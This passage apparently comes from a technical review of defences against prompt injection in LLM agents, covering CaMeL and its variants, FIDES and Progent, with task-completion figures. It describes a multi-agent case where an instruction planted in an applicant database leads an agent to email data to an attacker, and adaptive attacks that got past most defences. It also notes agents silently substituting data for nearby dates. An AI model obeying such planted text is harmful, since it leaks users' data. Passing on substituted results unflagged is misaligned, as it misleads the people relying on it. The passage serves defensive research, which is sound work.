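Software errors can also weaken a guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw that the *LLMbda Calculus* team found in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a plan sets a variable to show that a supplier has a safety certificate, and changes it only if the supplier's email says the certificate has expired. If the email doesn't say so, the variable keeps its original value and its trusted label, even though that value now depends on what the supplier wrote. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that features of Python, such as error handling, make it difficult to prove anything about a plan before it runs.

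*CaMeLoT* checks plans before they run by translating them into a simplified model of every path they could take. Its rules can therefore apply to a whole plan, whereas CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. For example, a company could require an approval before every order. The software would then reject any plan without that step and show the privileged model where the plan failed. The simplified model can include paths that would never occur, so the check sometimes rejects safe plans.

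Guarantees for single agents can also fail when the agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the sending agent. That agent's privileged model treated the request as coming from its user and planned an extra email to the attacker. The team proved that if agents can include tool results in their requests, any system with at least two agents and one untrusted source lacks control-flow integrity for some user request, even if each agent has it individually.

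Their solution, multi-CaMeL, closely resembles a parameterised query. Each agent sends its instructions in one field and any values from tools in another, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. The interpreter enforces the separation. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded in 949 cases per model. No attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but these attacks did not adapt to the model, unlike those in Chen and colleagues' more successful search.

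A proof of security also needs to rule out systems that are secure only because they do nothing. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that a formal definition should state what the attacker can control and what counts as a failure, and should separately require the system to work as expected when nobody attacks it. The paper finds existing permission systems difficult to compare because those systems share no such definitions. The requirement to work as expected is hard to formalise for a general assistant, since no algorithm can decide in general whether an answer is useful.

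### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it. The table gives the results and the share of tasks in each group that are not data independent.

| Task group | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies | Tasks that depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
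| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Average of the four groups | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | |

FIDES's completion rate was 8 points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same policies, and 16 points higher with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. But with GPT-4o it was 34 points lower than the unprotected agent's. Some of this loss comes from mistakes that a stronger model would avoid, such as confusing variable names.

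With policies on, the team counted no successful attacks against any of the designs. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted a few, but the team reclassified them after checking them by hand. Their exclusions included attacks that changed only the text of an answer. The result therefore shows that the policies prevented forbidden actions in these tests, but it provides little evidence about false or distorted answers.

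CaMeL lowers task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinator divides among four specialised agents. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share for those two by a further 0.85 points. Both versions also needed fuller tool descriptions, because the privileged model needs the format of a result before it receives one.

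Most of the failures happened because the agents had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes the result of one call showed that another was necessary, but the plan had no step for it. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the coordinator continued with its plan as if the dates were correct.

Agents that work through a command line are harder to protect this way. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control based on CaMeL, which barely changed the attack success rate. It also tested Progent, the permission system from Fei and colleagues' tests, which cut the share of completed tasks by 64 to 75 per cent on three of four models. One possible reason is that a single command-line tool can do almost anything, so rules about tools and their arguments are less able to separate safe actions from harmful ones.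 The results apply only to the team's own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent.

Progent did better on AgentDojo. Ma and colleagues selected five defences that kept the success rate of ordinary attacks on GPT-4o mini near zero, and their adaptive attacker got past all of them except Progent. The attacker's search used only a record of which attempts succeeded. Across ten defences and five models, they concluded that most defences were either insecure or prevented many tasks from being completed.

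### What applications use, and when people must approve

In August 2026, Red Hat called guardrails the most common protection against prompt injection. Guardrails are usually separate models that screen text, like the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues defeated. Red Hat considers stricter separation a good design but says developers must build it into each application, which slows adoption. Some current products use separate context windows without gaining this protection. In Claude Code, for example, the research instance's summary enters the main agent's window as ordinary text.

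Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that an agent can have only two of three qualities, which are being fast, smart and secure. For example, an agent that takes drive-through orders should be fast and secure, so it should handle only food orders and refer everything else to a manager. This trade-off is an opinion, not a proven limit, but it fits the performance that CaMeL and FIDES lose on open-ended tasks.

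Approval also depends on the person's attention. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Suppose an assistant asks the purchasing manager for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 10,000 results from an attack. The manager would see about one such request per working year, and approving everything without reading it would be right 9,999 times out of 10,000.

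Provenance records can reduce the number of requests and make each one more informative. The application could let the assistant send a comparison to an address that the manager typed, and ask only when the address came from somewhere else. It could then state in the request that the comparison is about to go to an address found in Supplier C's email.
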